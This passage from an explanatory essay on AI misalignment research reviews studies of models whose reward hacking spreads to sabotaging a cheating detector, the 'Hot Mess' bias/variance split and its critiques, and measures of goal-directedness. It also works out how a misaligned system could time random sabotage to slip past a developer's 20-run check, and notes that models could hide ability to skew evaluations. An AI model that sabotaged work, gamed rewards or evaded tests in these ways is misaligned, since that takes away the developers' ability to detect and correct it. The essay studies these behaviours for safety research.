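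*Shallow Beliefs* also describes an attempt to get the same protection by changing a model's beliefs, using training documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. After this training, the model expressed that view much more often, even under hostile questioning, and judged its own cheating more favorably. But the belief did not prevent the other misconduct. A model's stated view of cheating is therefore an unreliable guide to what it will learn from cheating.

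Cheating doesn't always spread to other misconduct. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained learned to cheat habitually, and GPT-OSS 120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither model showed the more serious kinds of misconduct. This may be because they learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without training on documents about cheating. But the models and tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

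Good behavior in a test also doesn't show that a remedy has worked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it. A developer who trained a model with a line permitting cheating should therefore test it both with and without that line.

In evolutionary biology's terms, the sabotage looks like a byproduct. Training favored cheating on programming tasks, and the sabotage came along with it, as the redness of blood came with hemoglobin. This history does not show that the sabotage was a malfunction rather than misalignment, because whether a behavior is misaligned depends on what it is directed at now, not on how it arose.

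Reed warblers illustrate the difference when they raise a cuckoo chick. Selection never favored feeding cuckoos, but the warblers bring the chick insects as skillfully as they would for their own young. Similarly, the model used its programming skill to weaken a tool for detecting cheating. A malfunction could have damaged the code in many ways, most of which would not have made cheating easier.

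A mismatch with the reward therefore doesn't show that a failure is harmless. If the sabotage never earned reward, an investigator should check whether it consistently serves some other purpose before looking for a bug.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model that sabotages code 12% of the time leaves it alone 88% of the time, which may seem too erratic for a system with a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this kind of inconsistency to classify failures. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

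error = bias² + variance

The bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, in which a system consistently pursues the wrong objective, and variance with a "hot mess" that pursues nothing in particular. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance.

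Researchers tested reasoning models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from inconsistency. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent.

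In the Qwen3 family of open models, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function, and found that bias fell faster than variance as the networks got larger. They concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

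Whether that follows depends on whether the split really separates misalignment from malfunction. For a task that a model either passes or fails, the split is easy to calculate. If the model passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p. The consistent part is (1 − p)² and the inconsistent part is p(1 − p), so the inconsistent share is simply p. Hägele and colleagues used a squared measure like this for their programming tasks. These are the results for three invented models:

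| Why the model fails | Average error | Consistent part | Inconsistent part | Inconsistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the skill and always fails | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| It makes a careless slip in 12% of attempts | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.106 | 88% |
| It sabotages 12% of attempts | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.106 | 88% |

The model with no skill gets the score associated with misalignment, and the score cannot distinguish the saboteur from the careless model. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes the first point with the example of a rock, which would be perfectly coherent by this definition. It also argues that the smaller networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. One of the paper's authors replied that the term "coherence" had caused confusion. They had measured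 how consistent a model's errors are from one attempt to the next.

Inconsistency can even be the best way to pursue a goal, as it may be for the digger wasps that choose at random between digging and entering burrows. A misaligned AI system could have a similar reason to vary its behavior. Suppose a developer checks 20 runs and withdraws the system if any of them contains sabotage. A system that wanted to sabotage as many later runs as possible, but couldn't tell the checks from real use, would choose the probability of sabotage s that maximizes

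s(1 − s)²⁰

The first factor is the rate of sabotage after release, and the second is the chance of passing all 20 checks. The best value of s is 1/21, or about 5%. If the developer could detect any regular pattern, the system should also choose at random when to sabotage. The system would be single-minded about sabotage, but if it passed all its other runs, 95% of its error would count as inconsistent.

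*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests one more possible explanation for the main finding, which is that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions rather than the model.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes an experiment that could separate some of the causes. If a model fails because an important fact has faded from its attention during a long task, repeating the fact just before the decision should correct the failure. Anthropic tried something close to this in its reruns with Mythos 5, and a last-minute reminder of the permitted targets helped.

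The split is more useful for choosing a remedy than for diagnosing a goal. If a developer runs three independent attempts and accepts the majority result, a failure rate of 12% falls to about 4%, whether the cause is carelessness or random sabotage. The same procedure doesn't help with a model that always fails. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance as theory predicts, but they note that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because it can't undo its actions.

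Hägele and colleagues divide bias, the consistent part of a model's error, into the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Calculating the reward-optimal behavior is a way to measure the second gap. They believed this gap was negligible in their own tasks, so their results provide little evidence about models that learned from a flawed reward. When the reward is flawed, they expect the second gap to account for more of the error as models become more capable.

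### Allowing for limited ability

Instead of checking whether a system always does the same thing, researchers can check how well a goal predicts what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and walks toward it 80% of the time. They don't require the mouse to be perfect. They consider every level of competence at getting cheese, assume that behavior is otherwise as random as possible, and choose the level that best predicts what the mouse does. The score is the improvement over predicting its choices by tossing a coin, measured in logarithms:

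0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that chose at random would score zero. One that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, but so would one that always avoided it, because the basic measure doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and working against it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving a negative score for working against the goal would fix this.

Reaching an easy goal provides weaker evidence. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid world, an agent with the best policy scored lower for reaching the target, because more of the possible policies would also have reached it.

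The score also depends on where the researcher observes the system and which goals they consider. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, the goals of reaching the coin and moving right would have predicted the agent's behavior about equally well. If the researcher considers the "goal" of taking exactly the actions the system takes, any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the highest possible score. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem relied on the same kind of empty explanation.

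A low score has more than one possible cause. A mouse that goes to the cheese half the time may not want it, or may be unable to tell where it is. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by measuring ability first. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance)

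In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model could measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% per measurement. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. A model that averaged 16.5 cm would score 0.6 if it was able to identify the two tallest blocks, but 1 if it was unable to do better than 16.5 cm.

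The researchers gave each model the parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block, to find out what it could do. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had separately. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

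Encouraging instructions helped only a little, and the length of the text didn't explain the shortfall. The models were able to do better, but their failure to do so need not have been a worrying kind of misalignment. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, much as an animal balances a goal against saving energy.

An optimality model could test that suggestion. For a block 7.5 cm tall, the typical error falls from 0.75 cm after one measurement to 0.53 cm after two, but the tenth measurement reduces it by only about 0.01 cm. An AI model that weighed accuracy against length should stop when another measurement is no longer worth the extra text, like a forager in the patch model. It should remeasure only blocks that might be among the two tallest. An AI model with a fixed habit would measure every block once, whatever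 the first results were.

The method assumes that models use more of their ability on the separate parts than on the whole. If a model held back on both, the researchers would underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. That would be a serious weakness when testing a system that might hide what it can do. The score also covers only the goal in the instructions, so a model could get a low score because it was pursuing a different goal effectively. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

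In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioral tests with measurements of what was happening inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way to a target square in grids of different sizes, and compared each move with the best one. The model did worse in larger and more cluttered grids, as an agent of limited ability would. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference to its performance.

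Some of the model's errors were systematic. One set of grids included a key that opened nothing. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The key had no value in the task, so a calculation based on the stated goal would not have predicted the attraction. The model may have learned to collect keys because they are usually useful in the text it was trained on, but the experiment didn't test where the attraction came from.

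The researchers also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and its target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such a map could help to explain a wrong move. The model has made a mistake about the world if it walks to where its map wrongly places the target, but something other than the target is attracting it if the map is right and it heads for a useless key. The maps that Arghal and colleagues recovered were too coarse to settle which explanation was correct for every move.
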